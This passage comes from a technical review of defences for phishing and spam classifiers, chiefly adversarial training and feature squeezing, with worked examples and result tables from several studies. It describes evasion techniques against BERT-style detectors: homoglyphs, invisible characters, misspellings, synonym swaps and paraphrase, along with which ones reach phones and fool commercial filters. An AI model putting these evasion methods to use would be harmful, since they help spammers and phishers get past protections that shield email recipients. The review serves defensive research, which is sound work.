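The paper calls the classifier a "discriminator", a word from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce realistic data by trying to fool another. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a review of work on images, points out that "adversarial training" has a different meaning for these networks. For a phishing detector, the aim is a better classifier, and the generated emails are only used to train it.

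Yoo and Qi worked out how to run such rounds at reasonable cost, using film and business reviews and pairs of sentences instead of email. Image researchers typically create new attacks for every small batch of training examples. That is impractical for text, because the attack software needs other neural networks to propose words or compare meanings, and these don't fit into the graphics processor's memory alongside the model in training. Yoo and Qi therefore generate the attacks between epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data. Their procedure is:

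1. Train for one epoch on the original texts.
2. Shuffle the texts and attack them one by one with synonym substitutions. Skip any text for which the attack fails.
3. Stop when the number of successful attacks equals 20% of the training set.
4. Train for one epoch on the original and altered texts, giving both losses equal weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 twice with new attacks on the updated model.

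Attacking more texts did not reliably help. When Yoo and Qi varied the share of texts they attacked from zero to 100% on film reviews, 20% gave the most robust model. They also found that adversarial training affected BERT, which summarises a whole text as one vector before classifying it, by bringing the vectors of an original text and its altered version closer together. Equal weights have a roughly similar effect in the toy filter, where losing one word no longer moves the score as far.

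The general procedure has changed little since 2021, but language models have begun to replace synonym tools as the attacker. *MultiPhishGuard* (Xue, Spero and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write new versions of phishing and legitimate emails, with instructions that range from swapping in homoglyphs to rewriting sentences. The detector's mistakes then guide the next versions. The detector consists of three GPT-4o agents that examine the text, the links and the metadata, and training adjusts the weight given to each agent's verdict. Training can therefore increase the weight of the metadata when the wording looks harmless, but it does not change the agent that reads the wording.

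Other recent systems train the attacker alongside the detector. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) does this to detect machine-generated text, but the method has not yet been shown to work on email.

### Perturbing the embeddings

The third procedure changes the embeddings instead of searching through words. Embeddings are numbers that, like pixels, can change by any amount, so the defender can use the gradient.

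Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, introduced this approach for text. Sajad (2025), in *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, applied it to DistilBERT. The method is called the fast gradient method because it takes a single step:

*δ* = *ε* · *g* / ‖*g*‖

Here *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, ‖*g*‖ is its length, and *ε* is the size of the step. Dividing by the length keeps only the direction, so every perturbation has length *ε*. The model processes the email twice, once with the original embeddings and once with *δ* added, and training minimises a combined loss:

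*L*(total) = *L*(clean) + *λ* · *L*(adversarial)

Sajad set *ε* to 0.01 and *λ* to 0.5. With this *λ*, the formula counts the adversarial loss half as much as the clean loss, although he describes the weighting as equal.

For example, suppose a model represents "verify" by the two numbers (0.3, 0.2) and computes a phishing email's score as 3 times the first number plus 4 times the second, minus 1.2. Let *ε* be 0.2 and *λ* be 0.5.

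1. The score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.5. The phishing probability is 0.62, and the clean loss is 0.47.
2. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.62) × (3, 4), or about (−1.13, −1.51). Its length is 1.89.
3. Dividing the gradient by its length gives (−0.6, −0.8). Multiplying by 0.2 gives *δ* = (−0.12, −0.16).
4. The perturbed embedding is (0.18, 0.04). Its score is 0.54 + 0.16 − 1.2 = −0.5, the probability falls to 0.38, and the adversarial loss is 0.97.
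5. The combined loss is 0.47 + 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.96. The training procedure then adjusts the model's numbers to reduce it.

A model could reduce the adversarial loss without becoming more robust. If training made all its embeddings a hundred times longer and its weights correspondingly smaller, its scores would stay the same, but a perturbation of length 0.2 would barely change them. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed average and spread.

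A single step is also a fairly weak search. In Mądry and colleagues' image experiments, networks trained on large one-step perturbations learned to handle only those and had no resistance to PGD. When the perturbations were small, a single step found nearly the same images as PGD and was a reasonable substitute. Sajad's step of 0.01 may be small enough for this to hold on email, but he tested his models on random character changes, not on a stronger gradient attack.

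### Perturbed embeddings and real emails

The perturbed embedding from the example, (0.18, 0.04), probably doesn't match anything a sender can type, because the model's vocabulary is a finite list of points. Suppose "confirm" is at (0.2, 0.3) and the misspelling "verfiy" is at (−0.2, 0.1). "Confirm" is only 0.14 away from "verify", within the step of 0.2, but it scores 0.6, so the model still catches it. "Verfiy" scores −1.4 and evades the model, but it is 0.51 away, so training with a step of 0.2 does not reach it.

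Embedding perturbations can therefore prepare a model for changes that nobody can make to a text, without covering easy ones. Miyato and colleagues recognised this and presented their method as a way to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary text, not as a defence. They argued that an attacker would presumably have no access to the embeddings.

Later researchers use adversarial training on embeddings as a defence anyway, hoping that a model which is stable around each embedding will also be more stable when the words change. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) states this as a hypothesis. It also describes embedding attacks as very crude proxies for real rephrasing, and has a language model paraphrase the malicious text instead. An attacker could send a paraphrase, unlike an altered embedding, but generating one takes much longer than calculating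 a gradient.

### Random noise is a different method

Sajad combines the fast gradient method with random typing errors. He alters about 10% of the characters in 30% of the training emails, often replacing letters with lookalikes such as "0" for "o". The typing errors do not depend on the classifier's weaknesses, so Sajad correctly calls this step data augmentation, the general term for adding modified copies of training examples. In adversarial training, the defender chooses changes because they raise the loss.

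The difference between a random step and a step along the gradient matters most for embeddings, which have many dimensions. Miyato and colleagues represented each word by 256 numbers, and their film reviews averaged 239 words, so an average review takes about 61,000 numbers. A random direction in a space that large is almost at right angles to the gradient. If the loss is roughly linear over a short distance, a typical random step changes it only about 1/250 as much as a step of the same length along the gradient.

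In a control experiment, the ordinary model had an error rate of 7.39% on unaltered film reviews. Training with random noise added to the embeddings reduced it to 7.20%, and training with adversarial perturbations reduced it to 6.21%. Adversarial training also changed which words the model treated as similar. In the ordinary model, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", presumably because the two words appear in similar sentences. After adversarial training, it was the nineteenth.

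Training on random typos can still be a useful defence. Random typos alter the text itself, so they expose the classifier to the broken word pieces that real misspellings produce, which embedding perturbations do not. In Sajad's tests on random typos, this training helped far more than the fast gradient method did. An attacker who picks the most damaging letter to change is harder to defend against, and random training may not include that particular change.

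### The label has to survive the change

All these procedures reuse the original label *y* for the altered email, so they work only if the label is still correct. If an attack tool turns "verify" into "ignore" and the defender adds the result to the training data as phishing, the classifier learns from a false label. Enough such examples would teach it that harmless wording is suspicious.

Yoo and Qi compared two ways of choosing substitute words. One picks near-synonyms using word embeddings adjusted to separate synonyms from antonyms. The other uses a language model to find words that fit the sentence, but these can easily have the wrong meaning, since "good" and "bad" fit in the same places. Models trained with the second method tended to be less accurate on ordinary text, probably because some substitutions changed the text's meaning and made its label wrong.

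Attack tools have automatic checks meant to prevent such errors. Yoo and Qi's tool requires each substitute to be the same part of speech as the original word, and it rejects a new text if a sentence-comparison model rates it as too different from the original. Neither check tests whether a phishing email would still work. A similarity score could easily miss the loss of an instruction to click, such as the one dropped from Denis and Meurant's rewritten USAA alert.

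Legitimate emails need the same care. Xue and colleagues ask GPT-4o for harmless, legitimate emails that resemble phishing, presumably such as a real security notice with an urgent tone. These help keep false positives down, but if the model adds a request for a password, the label "legitimate" may be wrong.

### Computing costs

The cost of adversarial training depends mostly on how often the defender has to search for new attacks.

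| Procedure | Extra computation |
|---|---|
| Random typos | Almost none |
| Alter the emails once | One attack per selected email, plus training on a larger set |
| New attacks in every round | One attack per selected email in every round |
| Fast gradient method | One additional pass through the model per batch, so about twice the cost of ordinary training |
| PGD with seven steps | Seven additional passes, so about eight times the cost |

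Searching through words is by far the slowest method. Yoo and Qi timed attacks on a BERT classifier using 1,000 film reviews. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds, or about 17 seconds per review. Just ranking the words of a long text takes hundreds of runs of the model. Yoo and Qi instead ranked all the words from a single gradient, which cut the time to 8,760 seconds. Replacing the large model that compares sentence meanings with a smaller one cut it further, to 5,988 seconds.

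Ahmed and Pourmoafi trained DistilBERT on 50,000 emails. For a dataset of that size, Yoo and Qi's schedule would need 30,000 successful attacks over three rounds. If each email took as long to attack as a film review and every attack succeeded, this would take about six days with TextFooler on the same hardware, or about two with the faster attack. A mail provider could divide the work among many processors, but even two days is a lot for a small organisation that wants to retrain every week. This helps explain the appeal of the fast gradient method, despite its loose connection to real emails.

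Even the slower methods need little computation compared with building a language model. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports experiments on spam classifiers built from the Pythia family of language models. The attack adds ten word pieces to an email and repeatedly changes them to raise the classifier's loss. Each round of adversarial training uses 1,000 examples. For some of the reported results, adversarial training used only 0.001% as much computation as the models' original training on general text.

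## Against which attacks does adversarial training protect an email classifier?

Adversarial training protects a classifier best against changes like those in its training data. The email tests described below mostly cover only such changes, so the evidence on unfamiliar attacks comes mainly from tests on text messages, film reviews, news and social media posts.

### Random typing errors

Sajad trained four versions of DistilBERT on a public collection of about 18,650 emails, 39% of them phishing. One version had no defence, and the others used the fast gradient method, random typing errors, or both. He then deleted, inserted and replaced random characters in the test emails and tested all four versions on them. The table shows accuracy by the share of characters altered.

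| Training | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.2% | 54.5% |
| Fast gradient method | 98.0% | 95.8% | 87.8% | 60.5% |
| Random typing errors | 97.9% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Both | 98.1% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from training on typing errors. At 20% noise, this raised accuracy by 37.1 points, while training with the fast gradient method alone raised it by 6.0. Combining the two gained only 1.6 points over typing errors alone, or about 45 of the roughly 2,800 test emails. At 10% noise, the combination gained 0.6 points, or about 17 emails. Sajad used a single random seed throughout, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

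Training on typing errors helped so much because the test used the same operations. Sajad altered about 10% of the characters in 30% of the training emails, so the 20% column tests heavier noise but not a different kind. The errors were also random, and he acknowledges that his training does not fully cover optimised attacks or paraphrases. One of his examples is a calmly worded phishing email that mentions "a minor issue" with a subscription renewal and asks the reader to review an attached document. The classifier with both defences labelled it legitimate with 71% confidence.

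Some of the errors that adversarial training prevented were false alarms. About 60.7% of the emails in the collection are legitimate, so a filter that let everything through would be 60.7% accurate. The undefended model was only 54.5% accurate at 20% noise, which means it must have flagged at least 10% of the legitimate emails.

Sajad repeated the comparison on a second collection, 39,154 mostly spam-related emails from a 2008 spam-filtering challenge. At 20% noise, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 67.6% without a defence and to 95.7% with both defences. He calls this a cross-domain test, but he trained new models on the second collection before testing them on it. The result therefore shows that the method works on more than one set of emails, but not that a trained model would stay protected on another organisation's mail.

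### Misspelled phishing emails

*Every Character Counts* reports a larger experiment, with 227,973 emails from eleven collections. The best of its three networks was CharGRU, which processes an email one character at a time and updates a running summary as it goes. The error counts below are calculated from the accuracy and the size of the test set, 34,915 emails.

| CharGRU's training | Test emails | Accuracy | Errors |
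|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 97.7% | 806 |
| Ordinary | Phishing emails misspelled | 96.0% | 1,390 |
| Adversarial | Phishing emails misspelled | 98.6% | 505 |

Even without a defence, CharGRU lost only 1.7 points when up to 10% of the characters were altered. Sajad's undefended DistilBERT lost 13.8 points with the same share of random errors. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different emails, but the difference is consistent with how the models represent text. A typo changes one or two of the characters CharGRU reads, but it can replace every word piece DistilBERT gets for that word.

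Surprisingly, the adversarially trained network made fewer errors on misspelled mail than the ordinary network made on unaltered mail (last row of the table). It may have learned to treat typos as a sign of phishing, because only phishing emails had added typos, both in training and in the test. Or the extra phishing examples may have made it a better classifier in general.

The trained network's score on unaltered mail would help to separate these explanations, because a network that relied mainly on typos should do worse on phishing emails without them. The paper describes such a test but gives no result for it, so 98.6% is weak evidence that the network recognises the underlying message despite the typos.

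The second recurrent network, CharBiLSTM, followed the same pattern, scoring 96.0% under attack before adversarial training and 98.1% after. The third model, CharCNN, has a reported accuracy of 93.7% on unaltered mail, but its reported recall, averaged over both classes in proportion to their size, is 75.8%. These two measures are equal by definition, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

The experiment also compared the adversarially trained CharGRU with LLaMA 3.2, a language model from Meta, on 1,000 altered emails. CharGRU labelled 94.9% of them correctly and LLaMA 76.8%. CharGRU, which has about 49,700 parameters, took 9 seconds on a laptop without a graphics processor, while LLaMA, which has 3.2 billion parameters, took about two hours.

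This is a good argument for using small models in a browser extension, which the researchers wanted to build. It is weaker evidence about robustness, because CharGRU had trained on emails from the same collections with the same kinds of typo, while LLaMA worked from a prompt. Without LLaMA's score on the unaltered versions, nobody can tell how many of its errors the typos caused. LLaMA 3.2 is also a small model by current standards.

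### Leaving an attack out of training

A held-out attack is a perturbation family that researchers deliberately leave out of adversarial training and use only for testing. The result is easiest to interpret alongside two other models, one without adversarial training and one whose training included the attack. Let *U* be the accuracy under attack of the model without adversarial training, *H* the accuracy when the attack is held out, and *F* the accuracy when training includes it. The share of the possible gain that carries over to the held-out attack is then:

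(*H* − *U*) / (*F* − *U*)

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* tests all three models on text messages instead of email. The researchers trained a small BERT model on 57,018 messages. They then made two adversarially trained versions by altering 10% of the spam and adding the altered messages to the training data. The full version was trained on nine kinds of change, and the limited version on only two of them, inserted letters and invisible characters. The table shows the share of altered spam that each model caught under the other seven kinds of change.

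| Change to the spam | No adversarial training (*U*) | Limited version (*H*) | Full version (*F*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space inserted in a word | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Letter deleted | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Letters swapped | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Letter replaced by a similar symbol, such as "0" for "o" | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Word replaced by a related word | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
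| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |
| Direction of writing reversed | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |

For the five visible changes at the top, the limited version came within 2.3 points of the full one. This small gap is weak evidence of transfer, because the model without adversarial training already caught 94% to 97% of this spam, leaving little room for improvement. That model did well because the changes were mild. They affected only words from a list of 500 common spam keywords, not links or phone numbers, and the character edits altered at most one character per word.

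Homoglyphs were far more effective. Without adversarial training, the model caught 41.3% of the altered spam. The limited version caught 79.7%, and the full version caught 99.5%.

The researchers conclude that protection carries over within a class of changes but not fully to changes with a different mechanism. The size of the remaining gap for homoglyphs supports this, though that gap is large partly because homoglyphs did so much damage to begin with. It looks less severe as a share of the possible gain. The limited version achieved 66% of the possible gain for homoglyphs and 50% for inserted spaces, even though the study puts inserted spaces in the same class as inserted letters.

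Protection learned from other attacks probably transfers poorly to homoglyphs because a Cyrillic letter introduces word pieces from another script, which the limited version's training messages would rarely have contained. An inserted letter, by contrast, breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces of Latin text, and training on such words can prepare a model for other broken words.

Training on an attack does not guarantee better protection against it either. The model without adversarial training caught 94.9% of spam with invisible characters. The limited version caught 98.7%, but the full version, whose training also included these characters, caught 94.6%. Covering more kinds of change may have weakened its protection against this one.

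As in *Every Character Counts*, the researchers altered only the unwanted messages. The full version caught more spam with homoglyphs (99.5%) than without them (97.9%), so it may have learned that a foreign letter inside an English word means spam. That would be a more useful shortcut than treating typos as suspicious, because ordinary English messages often contain typos but rarely mix alphabets within a word.

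### Do homoglyphs reach the recipient?

To check that the invisible changes worked in practice, the researchers sent ten messages of each type from an Android phone to another Android phone and an iPhone. They used both SMS and RCS, its internet-based successor. Homoglyphs and invisible characters arrived intact on both phones. The sending app corrupted the character that reverses text direction, so a spammer could not have delivered the attack in the last row of the table this way.

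The check used one SIM card in one country, and other networks may convert characters differently. It also did not test mail servers, although emails documented by Cisco Talos show that at least some invisible characters reach inboxes.

Homoglyphs also worked against commercial spam-filtering apps. Three of them caught 79% to 90% of the original spam, but only 40% to 43% after the researchers added homoglyphs.

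### Did test messages leak into the training data?

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* gives two conflicting accounts of where the altered training messages came from. According to the description of the method, the researchers took 10% of the spam in the test set. According to the description of the experiments, they took 10% of the spam in the training set and, for the limited version, used none of the 300 messages set aside for testing attacks. Taking them from the test set would be a mistake, because a model can score well on messages it has trained on without being robust.

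We can estimate how much this would matter. The 300 messages were a random sample of the test spam, so about 30 of them would also have been in the adversarial training data. The limited version caught 239 of the 300 homoglyph spam messages, or 79.7%. If it caught all 30 leaked messages only because it had trained on them, it would have caught 209 of the other 270, or 77.4%.

A leak of this kind would therefore inflate the homoglyph result by about two points, which would not change the conclusion. It would matter more for the visible changes, where the gain is only two to three points. The improvement on inserted spaces, for example, would shrink from 2.3 points to about 1.8.

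The number of test messages is also uncertain. The paper reports that one combination of classifiers caught 99.74% of the original spam, a rate that is impossible with 300 messages but would fit 391 out of 392. With either number, a difference of 0.3 points is a single message, so the limited version's slightly higher scores in some cases are not evidence that it outperforms the full one.

### From misspellings to synonyms

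Training on typos gave much less protection against changes of wording in a stronger test than in the SMS experiment, where the limited version caught 99.2% of the spam with replaced words. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, trained DistilBERT on film reviews, tweets and news articles. Each model trained for one epoch on the original texts, then for four on texts altered with either DeepWordBug's misspellings or TextFooler's synonyms. The researchers then attacked each model using TextFooler and PWWS, which both replace words with synonyms. The last three columns show accuracy under attack.

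| Texts | Attack | No adversarial training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| News | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Training on misspellings always helped, but it gave only 12% to 56% of the gain from training on synonyms. Dyrmishi and colleagues continued the misspelling training for up to 20 epochs, which produced four times as many altered texts. The gap did not close, so a shortage of examples did not cause it.

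Protection carried over from one synonym tool to the other. Training on TextFooler's texts raised accuracy under PWWS by 13 to 27 points, compared with 10 to 32 points under TextFooler. Similarly, in the text messages, training on inserted letters also helped against deleted and swapped ones.

The right-hand column shows, however, that models trained on synonyms from TextFooler still misclassified more than half of the texts when TextFooler attacked them again. The SMS attack could replace only words from a fixed list, and the undefended model caught 97.2% of the altered messages. TextFooler could change almost any important word and kept replacing words until the model's label changed. The strength of the attack matters at least as much as whether the training data included attacks from the same family.

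To find the reason, Dyrmishi and colleagues examined the vectors that the models compute for whole texts. The misspelled reviews formed tight clusters, while those with synonyms were spread much more widely (72% more for positive reviews). Training on misspellings therefore misses much of the space that synonym attacks can reach. But both tools moved the texts in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. This may be why training on misspellings helped at all.

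Their experiments on data other than text support this explanation. To detect traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), they trained models on PGD attacks that produced impossible traffic records. These models resisted every realistic attack in the test, on all three datasets. For malware, the unrealistic examples changed the data in different directions from the realistic attacks and by smaller amounts, and training on them gave little or no protection.

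Dyrmishi and colleagues call misspellings unrealistic and synonyms realistic, partly because a proofreading tool filtered out 87% of the successful misspelling attacks but only 7% of the successful attacks by TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. These labels are questionable for phishing, because real spammers do misspell words and TextFooler changed "Dear" to "Pumpkin" in one of Denis and Meurant's emails. The experiment is better evidence about how protection against one kind of attack carries over to the other than about which kind attackers will use in email.

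### Combining several classifiers

A defender who can't predict the next kind of change can also run several different classifiers on each message. A change that disrupts how one model splits words into pieces may have little effect on a model that represents text differently. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* reports tests of three voting rules. The minority rule labels a message spam if at least one classifier votes for spam, the majority rule if more than half do, and the consensus rule only if all do.

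Homoglyphs show the difference most clearly. The table gives the share of altered spam that each combination caught.

| Classifiers | Minority | Majority | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven published models | 83.4% | 24.7% | 7.9% |
| Seven models trained by the researchers | 85.0% | 17.6% | 2.0% |
| The best three of those seven | 83.4% | 45.4% | 18.4% |
| The same three, with the limited version of BERT | 88.6% | 48.6% | 20.6% |

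Under the minority rule, the attacker has to fool every classifier with the same message. Under the consensus rule, fooling any one of them is enough, so adding classifiers makes evasion easier. The majority rule also did badly because four of the researchers' own seven models caught only 7% to 32% of the spam containing homoglyphs, and together they could outvote the other three.

The best three were BERT, fastText (which represents words by fragments of their spelling) and an LSTM, a network that reads a message word by word. Alone, they caught 41.3%, 33.4% and 72.4% of the spam with homoglyphs. If their errors were independent, all three would miss a message with probability 0.587 × 0.666 × 0.276, or about 11%, so the combination would catch about 89%. It caught 83.4%, so they tend to miss the same messages. Adding the other four models raised this only to 85.0%.

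Replacing the ordinary BERT with the limited version raised the result to 88.6% according to the paper's table, or 91.4% according to its text. The limited version achieved 79.7% alone, while the full version, which was trained on homoglyphs, caught 99.5% alone. Training on a known attack therefore works better than voting, but voting offers some protection against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

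Under the minority rule, the false alarms of all the members also add up, which matters a great deal for ordinary mail. The researchers did not design an attack against the combination as a whole.

### Defending against many attacks at once

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of defences against four attacks. The main results come from a detector that classified 6,425 tweets about news events as rumours or not. DeepWordBug altered characters, and TFAdjusted replaced important words with synonyms. TREPAT had a language model rephrase parts of the text. ExplainDrive used an explanation tool to find the most important words and then altered the text at several levels. The table shows attack success rates, so lower numbers are better.

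| Defence | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 56.3% | 57.1% | 43.6% | 72.1% |
| Adversarial training with several models | 24.2% | 21.4% | 23.6% | 27.0% |
| Rewriting and averaging, BERT alone | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
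| Rewriting and averaging, five models | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

Ordinary adversarial training lowered attacks' success rates by only 4 to 12 points, and it helped least against rephrasing. Adversarial training on embeddings made almost no difference. This agrees with Sajad's result on email, where the fast gradient method added little protection against typing errors.

The last two rows show a method that Chai and colleagues developed. When a message arrives, a language model writes *N* new versions with the same meaning. The detector scores the original and the new versions, and the average score determines the label. The attacker has tuned one wording to fool the detector, so averaging in the scores of other wordings reduces its effect.

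Chai and colleagues derive a lower limit for the probability that the average gives the correct label:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − *σ*² / ((*N* + 1) *δ*²)

Here *σ*² is the variance of the detector's scores across wordings, and *δ* is the distance between the expected score and the threshold. If *σ* and *δ* are both 0.2, the limit is zero for a single message, so it guarantees nothing. With nine rewrites, the limit rises to 0.9.

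The formula is valid only if the scores vary independently, which is unlikely when one language model writes all the versions and the same detector scores them. If the correlation between any two scores were 0.5, the limit with nine rewrites would be only 0.45, and no number of rewrites could raise it above 0.5. The expected score must also be on the correct side of the threshold, so averaging won't help if the detector misclassifies the message however it is worded. The measured success rates are therefore better evidence for the method than the formula is.

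Chai and colleagues also built a more elaborate detector that combines rewriting, five models and adversarial training. They trained it on DeepWordBug, TFAdjusted and TREPAT and held out ExplainDrive for testing. The attack success rate was 10.6% for the three known attacks and 13.2% for ExplainDrive. Removing adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack by 3.9 points for the known attacks and 3.6 points for ExplainDrive.

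Adversarial training thus helped almost as much against the new attack as against the familiar ones. This is hard to reconcile with Chai and colleagues' statement that it mostly protects against attacks in the training data. The likely explanation is that ExplainDrive was a new tool from a familiar family of attacks. It relies partly on replacing words with synonyms, and the training data already included examples of this from TFAdjusted.

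Combining five models improved accuracy under the known attacks more than adversarial training did. Using only RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, instead of the five models lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 78.9%, while removing adversarial training lowered it to 81.7%.

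## What is feature squeezing, and how is it carried over from images to email?

Unlike adversarial training, feature squeezing simplifies the classifier's input and leaves the classifier itself unchanged. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed the method for image classifiers in *Feature Squeezing*. They argued that digital images contain far more detail than anyone needs to recognise them, which gives an attacker a lot of room to make harmful changes.

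### Squeezing an image

A greyscale pixel usually has 256 possible values, but people can read a handwritten digit with only two, black and white. One of Xu and colleagues' squeezers therefore reduces the number of values. If *v* is a pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, keeping *i* bits per pixel gives:

*v′* = round(*v* × (2^*i* − 1)) / (2^*i* − 1)

With one bit per pixel, values below 0.5 become 0 and higher values become 1. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.3 can raise a value from 0.1 to 0.4, but the squeezer turns both into 0. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the cut-off, and an image of a handwritten digit has few of those.

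Median smoothing works differently. It replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels in a small window around it, which removes isolated specks.

Each squeezer suits a different kind of attack. The one-bit squeezer raised accuracy from 0% to 100% against an attack that changes many pixels in a digit image by a limited amount. Against an attack that changes a few pixels drastically, it left accuracy at 0%, while median smoothing with a three-by-three window raised accuracy to between 59% and 67%.

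Squeezing reduces clean accuracy more on photographs than on digits. On a collection of small colour photographs, median smoothing raised average accuracy under eleven attacks from 2.3% to 77.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 94.8% to 89.3%.

### Two uses of the squeezed input

The simplest way to use feature squeezing is to classify only the squeezed version of the input. Xu and colleagues advise against relying on this alone, because attackers can exploit the squeezer itself. For example, an attacker can set every pixel of an image to either 0.49 or 0.51, so that it looks uniformly grey to a person but the one-bit squeezer turns it into any black-and-white picture the attacker wants.

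They recommend comparing the classifier's outputs before and after squeezing instead. A clean image should get nearly the same output both times, while an attack that depends on fine detail should not. The detector calculates the largest gap over all its squeezers:

gap(*x*) = max over *k* of ‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*ₖ)‖₁

Here *g*(*x*) is the classifier's list of class probabilities for input *x*, and *x*ₖ is the input after squeezer *k*. The L1 distance, written ‖·‖₁, adds up the absolute differences between the two lists. It ranges from 0, when the outputs are identical, to 2, when each output gives probability 1 to a different class. The detector flags the input if the distance exceeds a threshold.

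Setting the threshold requires only clean data. Xu and colleagues chose a value that no more than 5% of clean images exceeded. With 1,000 clean emails, a defender would sort the gaps from largest to smallest and use the 51st as the threshold, so at most 50 emails would exceed it.

The original results, all for static attacks, were:

| Images | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
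|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| Small photographs | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| Larger photographs | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

These detection rates are somewhat optimistic, because Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of squeezers and reported the one that worked best on the attacks. The thresholds for photographs are high because squeezing disturbs clean images too, and about one in twenty had a gap above 1.1. Later in 2017, *Adversarial Example Defenses* described adaptive attacks that evade the detector.

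A 5% false-positive rate is far too high for email. In Ahmed and Pourmoafi's hypothetical organisation, with 49,000 legitimate emails a day, the detector would flag 2,450 of them. Other ways of choosing the threshold can produce even more false positives. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, chose the threshold with the highest accuracy on a set with equal numbers of clean and altered images. On small photographs, it detected 95% of the attacks but also flagged 20% of the clean images, partly because the classifier's confidence was already low for many of them.

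Squeezing needs no retraining, so a defender can add it to an adversarially trained classifier. Xu and colleagues tested the combination on digits with an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.4, more than the 0.3 used in training. Accuracy under this attack was 14.8% with adversarial training alone, 87.6% with the one-bit squeezer alone and 94.2% with both.

### The detector on the toy filter

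With only two classes, the gap is twice the change in the phishing probability. Suppose the toy filter uses a spelling corrector as its squeezer. Correcting the misspelled email "Urgent verfiy account regards" raises its phishing probability from 0.475 to 0.818. The probability of "legitimate" falls by the same amount, 0.343, so the gap is about 0.69.

| Email | Probability before | Probability after | Gap |
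|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing: "Urgent verfiy account regards" | 0.475 | 0.818 | 0.69 |
| Phishing: "Urgent verfiy acount regards" | 0.214 | 0.818 | 1.21 |
| Phishing: "Urgent confirm account regards" | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0 |
| Legitimate: "Urgent acount regards" | 0.214 | 0.475 | 0.52 |
| Legitimate: "Verfiy meeting regards" | 0.036 | 0.154 | 0.24 |

A threshold of 0.6 flags both misspelled phishing emails and neither of the legitimate emails. Lowering it to 0.4 also wrongly flags the finance department's note, which has a typo. Raising it to 1.0 misses the phishing email with a single misspelling. No threshold catches the email with "confirm", because its gap is zero.

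Classifying only the corrected text would work just as well here, since both misspelled phishing emails score 0.818 and both legitimate ones stay below 0.5. It would also catch an email whose probability rises from 0.48 to 0.60, which has a gap of only 0.24. The comparison is more useful when the corrected email scores just below 0.5 but the size of the change is suspicious. A mail filter could use both rules and block any email that triggers either one.

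The L1 gap also does not show whether the phishing probability rose or fell. Correcting "Urgent account meeitng" lowers that probability from 0.65 to 0.38, which gives a gap of 0.54 even though the email now looks safer. A phishing filter could avoid such false alarms by counting only increases in the phishing probability.

### Squeezers for text

Brightness values have a natural order, so rounding them is easy. Text has no such scale, so a text squeezer needs an explicit rule for which strings count as the same. Xu and colleagues tested squeezing only on images, but they mention spelling correction as an example of how it could work on text. No single rule covers every kind of change to a text. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (2022) divides changes to online posts into ten types, and its two rule-based clean-up methods work on five of them.

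| Squeezer | Merges | Misses | Can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode normalisation | Styled and plain letters | Lookalikes from other alphabets | Superscripts, fractions |
| Homoglyph mapping | Lookalikes from different alphabets | Characters not in its table | Text in other alphabets |
| Removal of invisible characters | Words with and without zero-width characters | Words hidden by formatting | Some Persian spellings, combined emoji |
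| Spelling correction | Small misspellings | Synonyms, typos that form real words | Names, jargon, misspelled brands |
| Word splitting | Joined and separate words | Spaces inserted inside words | Usernames, product names |
| Merging synonyms | Words with similar meanings | Rephrased sentences | Differences in meaning and tone |
| Reading the displayed email as an image | Hidden text, most homoglyphs, text in pictures | Synonyms, visible typos, visible added text | Link addresses, headers |

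### Lookalike and invisible characters

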